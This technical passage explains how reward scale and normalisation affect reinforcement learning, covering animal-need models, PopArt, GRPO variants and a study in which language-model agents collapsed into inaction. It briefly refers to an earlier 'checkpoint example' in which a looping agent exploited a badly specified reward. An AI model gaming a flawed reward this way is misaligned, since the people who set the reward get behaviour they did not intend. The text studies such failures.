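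A simple network with Q = w₀ + w₁m, where m is the level of need, shows why need has to vary during training. Each correction changes w₁ by an amount proportional to the error times m. If m is zero throughout training, w₁ never changes, and the agent's behaviour when in need depends on the initial value of w₁. If m is always 2, training can determine the sum w₀ + 2w₁ but not the two weights separately. Larger networks have the same problem, although their estimates for untrained levels of need may happen to be good.

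To handle a need that the agent has never experienced, the engineer could split the network into two parts. The first would predict how much salt or sugar follows each cue, which it can learn in any state. The second would multiply each prediction by the agent's current need for that substance. The agent could then approach a salt cue on its first day of salt depletion, because the engineer had built in the multiplication rule that the rats presumably inherited.

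Van Swieten and Bogacz tested the benefit of a built-in rule in a small simulation, comparing their circuit with a Q-learner that divided the range of need into four or ten bands and stored a separate estimate for each. Both learned the correct utilities, but the Q-learner took many more trials and was slower with ten bands than with four. A neural network can share what it learns between similar levels of need, so its disadvantage might be smaller.

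### How fast to respond

Need also affects speed. In 2007 the neuroscientist Yael Niv and colleagues published a model in which an animal chooses how long to take over an action as well as which action to perform. Acting quickly costs effort, while acting slowly delays every reward that comes afterwards. If τ (tau) is the time taken, C is the effort cost constant and R is the average reward per second that the animal gets from its environment, the total cost of the action is

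C/τ + Rτ

The term C/τ is the cost of effort, and Rτ is the reward that the animal could have earned in the same time. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives −C/τ² + R = 0, so the best delay is

τ = √(C/R)

With C at 1 and R at 0.25, the best delay is two seconds. Quadrupling R to 1 halves it to one second.

The animal's own speed also affects R. Suppose it only presses a lever and each press earns r. Its net reward per second is (r − C/τ)/τ, which is highest when τ = 2C/r. The average rate is then r²/(4C). With C at 1, a reward of 1 gives a delay of two seconds and an average rate of 0.25, while a reward of 2 gives a delay of one second and a rate of 1. These values agree with the formula above. In this special case, pressing speed is proportional to reward size. Multiplying both the reward and the effort cost by ten would leave the speed unchanged.

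If the animal gets most of its reward elsewhere, doubling the reward for the lever hardly changes the average reward rate, R, and the animal presses at almost the same speed. A slow response can therefore mean that the environment offers little reward overall, even if the animal would choose this reward over every alternative.

Hunger makes each piece of food worth more, which raises R. The squared-distance reward for two units of food falls from 36 to 4 as the deficit shrinks from 10 to 2. If that reward stayed constant at each deficit, a rat that did nothing but press for food would take nine times as long over each press at the smaller deficit. Van Swieten and Bogacz note that Niv and colleagues choose the size of the reward in each state by hand rather than deriving the effect of hunger in this way.

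Niv's model links R to the slowly changing background level of dopamine, which would explain why blocking dopamine makes rats run slowly to sugar that they still drink. The model also predicts that a higher R will speed up everything the animal does, including actions unrelated to the reward. The amphetamine experiment fits this prediction poorly, because the drug increased lever pressing only during the sugar cue, whereas a general rise in R should have increased it throughout. The model may describe the background pace of behaviour while a separate process produces the bursts of pressing during the cue. Clearer evidence against the model would be finding no change in speed when an environment became much richer while need and effort costs stayed constant.

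### "Liking" as an early estimate

All these models concern pursuit and don't explain why animals have a separate pleasure reaction. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that "liking" helps animals learn from delayed rewards. Survival depends on how nutritious food is, but digestion takes time, and the animal may do many other things before it is complete. Taste gives the animal an immediate estimate of the food's nutritional value, which digestion can later correct.

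In Dayan's model, taste supplies a potential φ (phi) of the kind used in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the prediction error becomes

δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a food has a nutritive reward of 1 and its taste raises φ from 0 to 1. The animal gets a positive error of 1 as soon as it tastes the food, so it can learn at once that whatever it just did was worthwhile. When digestion is complete, φ returns to 0, and this fall cancels the nutritive reward. If the food contains no nutrition, nothing offsets the fall, and the negative error gradually removes the value the animal had learned.

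Dayan simulated three flavours with a learning rate of 0.4. The table gives each flavour's potential and reward, the value the model would assign after one taste, and the value the model eventually reaches.

| Flavour | Potential from taste | Nutritive reward | Value after one taste | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, not nutritious | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
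| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The order of preference reverses completely. Making a taste twice as pleasant doubles its initial attraction but does not change how strongly an experienced animal pursues it, because the contributions of the potential cancel. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested all three flavours in this way. Researchers could run one using a tube into the stomach, which lets them pair the taste of one substance with the digestion of another.

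Some results fit the proposal. The artificial sweetener sucralose activates dopamine neurons although it has no nutritional value. One study found that it released as much dopamine as sugar in the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens. Experiments that bypass the mouth suggest that signals from the gut strongly influence how much animals eat in the long run.

The delay between eating and digestion is harder to explain, because the potential has to stay high until digestion signals whether the food was nutritious, and the animal has to remember which food the signal refers to. When Dayan made the potential fade too early, the learned value rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered. Real animals often confuse nutritious and non-nutritious pellets that they eat less than two minutes apart. The signal from the gut can also be misleading. Fructose can taste sweeter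 than glucose, and the liver can make good use of it, but it apparently produces little "wanting" once swallowed.

Dayan's simulations do not explain the salt lever, because they learn "wanting" from experience by the temporal-difference rule. They could include bodily need only if something like κ or a homeostatic reward changed r. The strongest evidence against the shaping account would be animals that had no trouble learning from digestion but kept working indefinitely for a sweet taste with no nutritive or other benefit. Under that account, the drive should eventually disappear, however much the animals "liked" the taste.

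## Experiments on reward scale in game-playing and control agents

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but a neural network may learn that policy at one scale and fail to learn it at another. Researchers have shown this by changing only the reward scale. The resulting differences in behaviour can look like differences in drive, but many are failures of training.

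### How scale affects a network

A neural network computes its output from adjustable numbers called weights. When a network estimates values, each update usually changes the weights in proportion to the error, the gap between the estimate and the return. Larger rewards therefore cause larger updates. A higher discount factor, γ, has the same effect, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

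This would be harmless for an agent that kept a table of estimates starting at zero, as in the delivery robot example. But in a network, the layers multiply one another's outputs. For example, a tiny network with two weights, a and b, might estimate the return as a × b. For a return G and a learning rate η, each update adds η(G − ab)b to a and η(G − ab)a to b. If both weights start at 0.1, η is 0.1 and G is 1, the estimate climbs steadily and reaches 0.9 after about 35 updates. If G is 100, the estimates after the first four updates are 1.2, 143, about 1,600 and about 34 million. If G is 0.1, the weights grow by only 0.9 per cent in the first update, compared with 9.9 per cent when G is 1.

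A learning rate of 0.001 would fix the problem for the learner with a return of 100, but changing the reward scale is not always equivalent to changing the learning rate. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, explain that the learning rate alters the length of an update but not its direction, while the reward scale moves the target and so can reverse the direction. For example, if a new network gives an estimate of 0.5 and the return is 1, the update raises the estimate. If the engineer divides the rewards by ten, the target is 0.1 and the update lowers the estimate.

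Reward scale can also stop, or nearly stop, parts of the network from learning. Some networks use units with a limited output range, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. Large targets push these units towards the flat ends of the curve, where a change in the input hardly changes the output, so the units learn very little. This is called saturation. Another common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU whose input is negative for every example is "dead", because small changes to its weights have no effect. Wu and colleagues argue that small rewards can cause this, since the network lowers its outputs to match small targets and may push some units' inputs below zero.

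Optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which determine how the network's weights change. This can cancel the effect of reward scale on the policy's updates, but does not remove the mismatch between the rewards and the network's initial value estimates.

### What happened when researchers rescaled rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of multiplying rewards by a constant, which other researchers were already doing, often with a factor of 0.1. They trained simulated robots with DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates the value of actions and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. They ran each setting with five random seeds, which determine the networks' starting weights and other chance events.

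Rescaling the reward often had a large effect, but no factor was consistently best. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01. The effect also changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range. This suggests that the network is one cause, since the task stayed the same.

Five seeds are few for such a comparison. Henderson and colleagues also ran a different algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly, so some of the inconsistency between reward scales could be due to chance.

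Wu and colleagues examined the internals of networks trained on simulated robots. They used DDPG and A2C, an algorithm that combines a value network with a policy that learns from advantages. When they multiplied the value network's rewards by a factor, they divided its estimates by the same factor before passing them to the policy, so any change in performance had to come from how well the value network learned.

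Larger reward scales generally worked better, and a factor of 5 or 10 usually did no harm. On a walking task, A2C with a factor of 0.5 never reached a satisfactory solution, and more of its ReLUs were "dead", meaning inactive across whole batches of data. This result conflicts with the common practice of shrinking rewards to a tenth. Dead units explain only part of the effect. Two other kinds of unit that cannot die this way were also sensitive to reward scale, and when learning rates were compared, some networks with more dead units earned higher returns than networks with fewer. Wu and colleagues also warn that very large rewards can produce gradients too large for training to converge.

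In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) studied PPO, an algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update. Earlier researchers had found that PPO depended heavily on a complicated scheme that divided rewards by the standard deviation of the accumulated returns. Hsu and colleagues multiplied rewards by a constant instead and got the same performance. On three simulated robots, Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, scaling more than doubled the average reward compared with no scaling.

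Hsu and colleagues suggest that the constant brought the rewards to about the same scale as the initial value estimates. An advantage combines a reward with the difference between two estimates, so rewards much larger than the estimates outweigh the value network's contribution. During the first 100 steps, scaling made the distribution of advantages smoother, most of all on the three robots that benefited most. This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether better initial estimates would have worked as well as scaling.

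### Clipping and PopArt

Scaling rewards by a single constant is of little use when one agent design must learn dozens of games with very different scores. A common solution is reward clipping, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. The agent learns from the clipped rewards, so its updates are of similar size across games.

Clipping rewards at 1 makes a reward of 100 equal to a reward of 1. Suppose an agent has time to collect either three coins worth 1 each or a treasure worth 100. After clipping, the coins are worth 3 in total and the treasure is worth 1, so the agent takes the coins. Dividing every reward by 100 instead would have kept the treasure worth more than the coins. If all the rewards in a game are above 1, the clipped agent maximises the number of times it scores, regardless of the size of each reward.

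Clipping also reduces large penalties to −1. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of winning 1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 has an expected reward of −39.4 before clipping and +0.2 after it, so a well-trained agent would keep accepting the gamble. Someone who compared its behaviour with the game's real scores might think the agent was indifferent to huge losses, but it had never received a penalty larger than 1.

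PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts to the size of the returns while keeping the original rewards. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns.
2. The network learns a normalised value n, from which the algorithm calculates the ordinary value, V = μ + σn.
3. The algorithm measures errors in normalised units, so typical errors are of similar size whether the game pays in ones or thousands.
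4. When the mean and standard deviation change to μ′ and σ′, the algorithm adjusts the weights w and the constant term b in the network's last layer:

w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The last step prevents updates to μ and σ from changing every value estimate. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the network outputs 2 for some state, so the state's value is also 2. The agent then discovers some large rewards, which raise μ to 10 and σ to 20. Without the adjustment, the state's value would jump to 10 + 20 × 2 = 50. The adjustment changes the output to (2 − 10)/20 = −0.4, so the value stays at 10 + 20 × (−0.4) = 2.

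In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) first tested PopArt on a chain of nine states. The agent started in the middle. Each move left gave a reward of −1, each move right gave a small positive reward, and reaching the right-hand end gave 9 more. The researchers multiplied all the rewards by various constants and trained 20 copies of an A2C agent for 5,000 steps at each scale. Ordinary A2C performed much worse when the scale was well above or below 1, while A2C with PopArt did better across several orders of magnitude.

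These agents stored their estimates in tables, so saturated or dead units cannot explain the failures. A more likely cause is the policy update, which is proportional to the advantage. If rewards are very large, a few early results can push the probability of one action close to 1 before the agent has tried the other enough. If rewards are tiny, 5,000 steps may be too few to move the policy far from chance.

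On 57 Atari games, Hessel and colleagues compared A2C agents that used raw rewards, clipped rewards or PopArt, with eight seeds per game. The raw-reward agent did very badly, even though it used RMSprop and a cap on gradient size. It also received a fixed bonus for randomness, which has less influence when rewards are large, so training difficulties may not explain the whole difference. Clipping beat PopArt overall, even though it changes the goal. In many Atari games, scoring often is a good way to score highly, and rewards of equal size may be easier to learn from. PopArt did much better on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy.

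The researchers then tested two complete agents on 28 robot-control tasks without retuning them for the new tasks. One agent had PopArt and other adaptive components, and the other had clipping and other settings designed for Atari. The adaptive agent did better on average. The rewards in these tasks already lay between 0 and 1, so clipping left them unchanged and its loss of information cannot explain the difference. The advantage must have come from PopArt's normalisation of returns, the other components, or both.

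### Several tasks in one network

When one network learns several tasks, reward scale also affects how the tasks share its capacity. Suppose a network learns two games at once, and its errors are typically around 100 in the first and 1 in the second. All else being equal, the first game's gradient on the shared weights is 100 times as large as the second's. When the two games require opposite changes to those weights, the weights therefore move in the direction that reduces error on the first game.

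Capping the overall gradient does not help the second game. If the two gradients point in independent directions and have sizes of 100 and 1, a cap of 5 shrinks them to about 5 and 0.05. The agent then learns the second game a twentieth as fast as it would if trained on that game alone. Frequent rewards have a similar effect to large ones, because they add up to larger returns and give the network something to learn from on more steps.

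A task's share of the learning therefore depends on the size and frequency of its rewards, not on how important the task is to the engineer. A warehouse robot might receive 100 for each shelf it tidies and −1 for each near miss with a person. Its network may take a long time to learn how to avoid near misses, even if they are so rare that avoiding them would barely slow its tidying.

The differences in scale can be enormous. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, measured the average loss, a quantity based on the squared error, on the 57 Atari games. It was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others. They propose dividing every temporal-difference error by σ, where

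σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × mean(G²)

Here R is the reward and G is the return. The discount factor γ varies because it is zero at the last step of an episode. For an episode of ten steps with γ at 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the end, σ is 0.35. If the reward is 100, σ is 35, so the scaled errors stay the same size.

Simpler scaling formulas can miss how hard returns are to predict or learn. If an agent gets exactly 1 at every step, the standard deviation of its rewards is zero, although its returns may be large and hard to predict. The standard deviation of the returns ignores their order, so it is the same whether they change smoothly or jump about, even though the jumpy sequence is harder to learn. Schaul and colleagues also rescaled the errors instead of the rewards, which keeps the values in their original units. For an agent that chooses by softmax at a fixed temperature, rescaling the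 values would change its action probabilities.

Their method brought the losses on all 57 games into a narrow band. It helped performance most when one network had to learn several targets with different discount factors and with both clipped and unclipped rewards. These targets all came from the same game, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about learning different games together. Normalisation gives the tasks a more equal influence but does not account for which task matters most. The engineer can then add weights that reflect their importance.

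Researchers handle reward scale in different ways. According to Schaul and colleagues, methods in use by 2021 included clipping rewards, clipping gradients, applying non-linear transformations to rewards or values, and using separate networks. Some newer algorithms for language models normalise rewards within a group of attempts. Engineers who build a reward from several parts often still choose the weight of each part by trial and error.

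### Effort costs that stop an agent acting

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, tried to make that choice more systematic. They trained 517 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The reward at each step was

bonus weight × bonus − distance weight × distance − effort weight × effort

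In the main task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The bonus was 1 for a correct press, and the distance term depended on the gap between the fingertip and the button. The researchers compared four measures of effort. All four penalised strong muscle signals, and some also penalised features such as jerky movement.

| Parts of the reward | Usual result in the button task |
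|---|---|
| Bonus only | Presses the green button, moves randomly for the others |
| Distance only | Reaches the right button but touches it from the side |
| Bonus and effort | Does not move |
| Bonus and distance | Succeeds almost every time |
| All three, moderate effort weight | Usually succeeds, depending on the effort measure |
| All three, effort weight above 10 | Fails or presses only the nearest button, with three of the four effort measures |

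With a distance term and no effort penalty, the arm succeeded every time at bonus weights from 0.5 to 100. This 200-fold increase made no difference to the finished behaviour, although large bonuses could slow training. Policies with weights of 8, 50 and 100 needed 12, 17 and 24 million steps respectively to settle. With a weight of 0.25, the arm usually approached the buttons without pressing them.

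Changing the effort weight had clearer effects. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 60 policies, used an effort measure that combined muscle signals, jerkiness and mechanical work. At twenty times the standard weight, the arm pressed only the buttons nearest its starting position. As the weight fell, it pressed more buttons, and eventually all four. At a twentieth of the standard weight, it sometimes struggled with the red button, apparently because the effort penalty was too small to make it abandon an awkward movement. In the later study, some arms with very large effort penalties did not move at all.

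### Failure to learn and weak drive

A robot arm that stays still may have learned that pressing a button is not worth the effort, or it may never have learned how to get the bonus for pressing it. Suppose a press earns a reward of 8 and the movement carries an effort penalty of 5. Ignoring discounting, an arm that stays still misses a net gain of 3, so it has failed to learn. If the penalty is 10, staying still is the best policy, and the arm's drive to press the button is rightly too weak to outweigh the penalty.

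The arms trained with only a bonus and an effort penalty probably stayed still because they had not learned about the bonus. The earlier study tried bonuses of 1, 8 and 50, and none of them produced any movement. If the problem had been weak drive, the largest bonus should have overcome it, unless the effort penalty for a press was more than 50. An arm that moves at random incurs the effort penalty at once but may hardly ever press the right button, so it can learn to keep still before it learns about the bonus. Selder and colleagues found that the same combination worked with three of the four effort measures in a task where the arm had to follow a moving target. The arm earned the bonus at every moment its finger was inside the target, so it had many more chances to discover the bonus. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers did only one training run for most settings without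 a distance term.

Weak drive is a better explanation when an arm has a distance term to guide it but stops moving as its effort weight rises. Selder and colleagues explain it this way, saying the effort penalty outweighs the incentive to act. But a heavier effort weight also makes the rewards larger in total, which can disrupt training. To find out which happened, a researcher could take an arm that learned to press the buttons under a light effort penalty and calculate what its movements would earn under the heavy one. If they would earn more than staying still, the motionless arm has failed to learn. If they would earn less, staying still may be the right response, although a movement that takes less effort might still earn more.

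The remedies also differ. An agent that has not learned needs guidance, more exploration or better-scaled errors, and a bigger bonus may not help. An agent with weak drive needs a larger bonus relative to its costs. In the HalfCheetah experiment, Henderson and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by the same factor, so running was as worthwhile relative to standing still at a scale of 0.001 as at 1. The agent's failure at tiny scales was therefore a failure to learn, though it might have looked like indifference to a small reward.

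## Reward size in the training of language models

Multiplying every reward by 100 can ruin the training of a simulated robot. It changes almost nothing for many language models, because the training algorithm divides the rewards by their spread before using them. Engineers then don't have to choose a reward scale, but they also can't make one task matter more by raising its reward. The division can also make a bonus they meant to be negligible dominate the training.

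### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common way to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. A training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. These answers form a group.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
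3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. It makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a KL penalty stop the model from moving too far.

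If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the correct answer earns 100 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation become 100 times as large, so the advantages stay the same.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
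|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 43.3 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 75, −25, −25, −25 |
| 100, 1, 0, 0 | 43.2 | 1.73, −0.56, −0.59, −0.59 | 74.75, −24.25, −25.25, −25.25 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first two rows. The size of the reward cancels either way.)

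Relative size still matters within a group. In the third row, an answer with a reward of 1 gets almost the same negative advantage as one with a reward of 0, because another answer received 100. However, the division removes differences in reward scale between prompts. If an engineer sets the reward at 100 for each correct maths answer and 1 for each correct program, the two subjects have the same influence on training, other things being equal. To favour maths, the engineer would have to include more maths prompts or multiply their advantages after the division.

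Larger rewards would normally weaken the effect of the KL penalty. This usually doesn't happen in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards to cancel their scale, then typically applies the penalty separately.

In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that leaves out the division. The last column of the table shows its advantages. A prompt with a reward of 100 now influences the model's training 100 times as strongly as one with a reward of 1. This lets engineers set priorities through reward size, but it brings back the problem that PopArt was designed to solve in Atari games, where tasks with large scores dominate training.

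### Which tasks get the most weight

The division also changes which tasks training favours, even if every correct answer earns a reward of 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the effect for pass/fail rewards.

If k of the G answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ and each wrong one has −(k/G)/σ. Let u₊ be the average change to the model's weights that would make a correct answer more likely, and u₋ the average change that would make a wrong answer more likely. The average update over the group is then

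[k(G − k)/G²] × (u₊ − u₋)/σ = σ²(u₊ − u₋)/σ = σ(u₊ − u₋)

Without the division, it is σ²(u₊ − u₋).

In a very large group, σ² approaches p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the task. The Dr. GRPO update then follows the gradient of p, so Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate. The GRPO update is the same gradient multiplied by

w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

This weight is 2 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1 or 99 per cent of the time. It is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximises the average of that function instead of the average success rate. Raising a success rate from 1 to 2 per cent, or from 98 to 99 per cent, counts about 4.2 times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. Giving extra weight to tasks that the model already solves almost every time is an odd choice if the aim is for it to learn new things.

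A large weight does not make the update large. In the simplest case, a single parameter controls the success rate p on each task, and a small change in that parameter changes p in proportion to p(1 − p).

| Success rate | GRPO weight | Size of GRPO update | Size of Dr. GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

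GRPO and Dr. GRPO both produce the largest updates on tasks of medium difficulty. Under GRPO, a task the model solves 50 per cent of the time gets an update 5 times as large as one it solves 1 per cent of the time. Under Dr. GRPO, the update is 25 times as large.

The groups used in practice are too small for the full weighting to appear. When a model solves a task 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so all their advantages are zero. Averaged over every possible group of eight with Bay and Yearick's exact formula, the weight is only about 2.6 at a success rate of 1 per cent and 1.9 at 50 per cent. They calculate that a task with a 5 per cent success rate needs a group of 69 answers to get 95 per cent of the large-group update.

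Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The division raised the share of the training signal that came from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. At a group size of eight, 44 per cent of groups would be all correct or all incorrect. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, and GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Each prompt was just a success probability, so the simulation leaves out how training on one real prompt can interfere with another when they share a network.

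### A tiny bonus that took over

If the reward is only pass or fail, a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on training. If there is also a small bonus, the failed attempts can differ in the bonus alone, and the division magnifies that difference. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, reports what happened when language models were trained this way.

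The models were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their main task was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores in at most 50 moves. Finishing the chore earned a reward of 10, failing earned 0, and each invalid action subtracted 0.1. GRPO compared four attempts at the same chore.

At each move the model also predicted a few facts about what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the next observation and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in this score times a coefficient λ (lambda), normally 0.1:

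bonus at step t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

Over a whole attempt, these bonuses add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀), which is at most 0.1, or 1 per cent of the reward for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem for that method does not cover it, because Φ depends on the model's own predictions as well as the state of the game.

To see why so small a bonus matters, suppose that all four attempts fail. Attempt i then has a total reward of λs_i − p_i, where s_i is its total change in prediction score and p_i its penalty for invalid actions. If the penalties are equal, they disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the advantage is

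λ(s_i − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the s values. The coefficient λ has cancelled. If the s values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001.

If one attempt in the group succeeded, the bonus would have only a small effect, as intended. With total rewards of 10, 0.1, 0 and 0, the bonus makes the second attempt's advantage only 0.02 higher than that of the last two. In the group where every attempt failed, the same bonus of 0.1 makes a difference of 2.31, about 100 times as much.

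The cancellation holds only if the bonus varies much more within the group than the penalties do, and much more than the tiny constant that programs add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If λ is so small that the penalties vary more, the advantages mostly reflect the penalties.

Wang's software magnified the bonus more than this example suggests, because it treated every move as a separate sample and normalised up to 200 samples together. The largest possible advantage among 200 samples is about 14, compared with 1.5 among four under the same formula. The limit of 0.1 on the total bonus did not prevent this, because the software divided by the spread of the bonuses for single moves.

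Wang tested the cancellation with the 4-billion-parameter model by changing λ tenfold.

| λ | Size of advantages in groups of failures | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | about 9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | about 7.2 | 1.0% |
| No bonus | not applicable | 49.5% |

Every run with the bonus collapsed, and the advantages showed no trend as λ grew. The larger and smaller models also collapsed at the normal λ. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate climbed to 34 per cent, then began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero by step 85. As the model failed more often, more groups contained only failures, and the prediction bonus increasingly determined the updates. In two runs with larger groups, Wang recorded the share of groups with no success, which rose to 100 per cent and stayed there.

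The collapsed models predicted their next observation perfectly because they hardly did anything. In a replay, the smallest model visited 1.25 locations per game, while a healthy model visited 4.6. The smallest model repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time and made fewer invalid moves than the healthy one. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wanted to avoid surprises would not sit in a dark room for ever.

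A model that finishes the chore earns about 10, while one that stays in one place earns at most 0.1. The reward therefore strongly favours finishing, even though a model that stays put may appear to value predictability more than success. Wang's models learned a very poor policy despite this reward, which makes this a failure of training. In the checkpoint example, the reward itself was bad, and the looping agent had found the best policy for it.

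### What rescued the models

Training without the division from the start prevented the collapse. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in the small checks during training and in a later test on 140 games.

| Training method | Checks during training | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Bonus, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
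| No bonus, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| GRPO with bonus, ignoring groups of failures | 39.6% | 40.7% |

The results in the third and fourth rows are too close to distinguish, so the bonus did not help even when it was harmless. Ignoring the groups of failures also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23 and 77 per cent of the samples at each step. Removing the division after a model had already collapsed did not help. The success rate stayed at zero in all 11 checks over the next 50 steps, because the model had no successes to learn from.

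Results with other algorithms also suggest that the division causes the collapse. An algorithm that kept the division within groups collapsed on the same task, but three others did not. One of those three divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. The batch includes successes as well as failures, so the divisor doesn't depend only on a group of failures.

For the model to get stuck at zero, the bonus had to be something it could control. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of similar spread, the success rate fell to 23.4 per cent but the model never got stuck at zero. The original failure also appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a small catalogue, the bonus reduced success from 60.4 to 1.0 per cent, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4 per cent.

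The experiments have several limits, most of which Wang acknowledges. All the models compared came from one family, used one software framework and one kind of prediction bonus, and had a quarter of the usual training. Most variants ran only once. The penalty for an invalid action was as large as the normal λ and ten times the smallest λ, and the software did not record how much the penalty and the bonus each contributed to the spread. The test of λ therefore cannot show by itself that the bonus caused the collapse. Wang's better evidence is that models with the same penalties but no bonus did not collapse.

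The mechanism explains why the collapse happens better than it explains when. Wang also registered predictions before the runs finished, and some were wrong. Wang predicted that the largest model would collapse last, but it reached zero before the middle one. Larger groups were also predicted to delay the collapse. Groups of 8 did, but groups of 16 collapsed slightly sooner than groups of 4.

Some collapses in the study had causes other than rewards. Wang also trained the models to copy the correct predictions as a separate exercise, with no prediction bonus. This was harmless at 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion it led to permanent collapse in two of three runs.

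### Several rewards in one total

Engineers often reward a model for several things at once, such as a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length. The usual method is to add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this can hide differences between answers. (This is Shih-Yang Liu, not the Liu of Dr. GRPO.)

Suppose a group has two answers, each scored by two pass/fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the second answer passes both tests instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. Removing the division by the standard deviation gives the two cases different advantages, but Liu and colleagues show that in larger groups it only modestly increases the number of distinct sets of advantages.

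GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In the example, the advantages are −1 and 1 when one test is passed, and −2 and 2 when both are. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow as engineers add more rewards.

The change also affects how much each reward counts. In a tool-calling task, an answer earns between −3 and 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. The table shows a made-up group of four answers, before the final rescaling.

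| Answer | Correctness | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Right, bad format | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

Under GRPO, correctness matters six times as much as format, in proportion to their reward sizes. Under GDPO, the two matter equally, so a wrong answer in a good format does as well as a right answer in a bad one. Multiplying the correctness reward by 100 would not change this. An engineer using GDPO has to express priorities as weights applied after the normalisation.

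Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the tool-calling task five times with each method and tested it on a public benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
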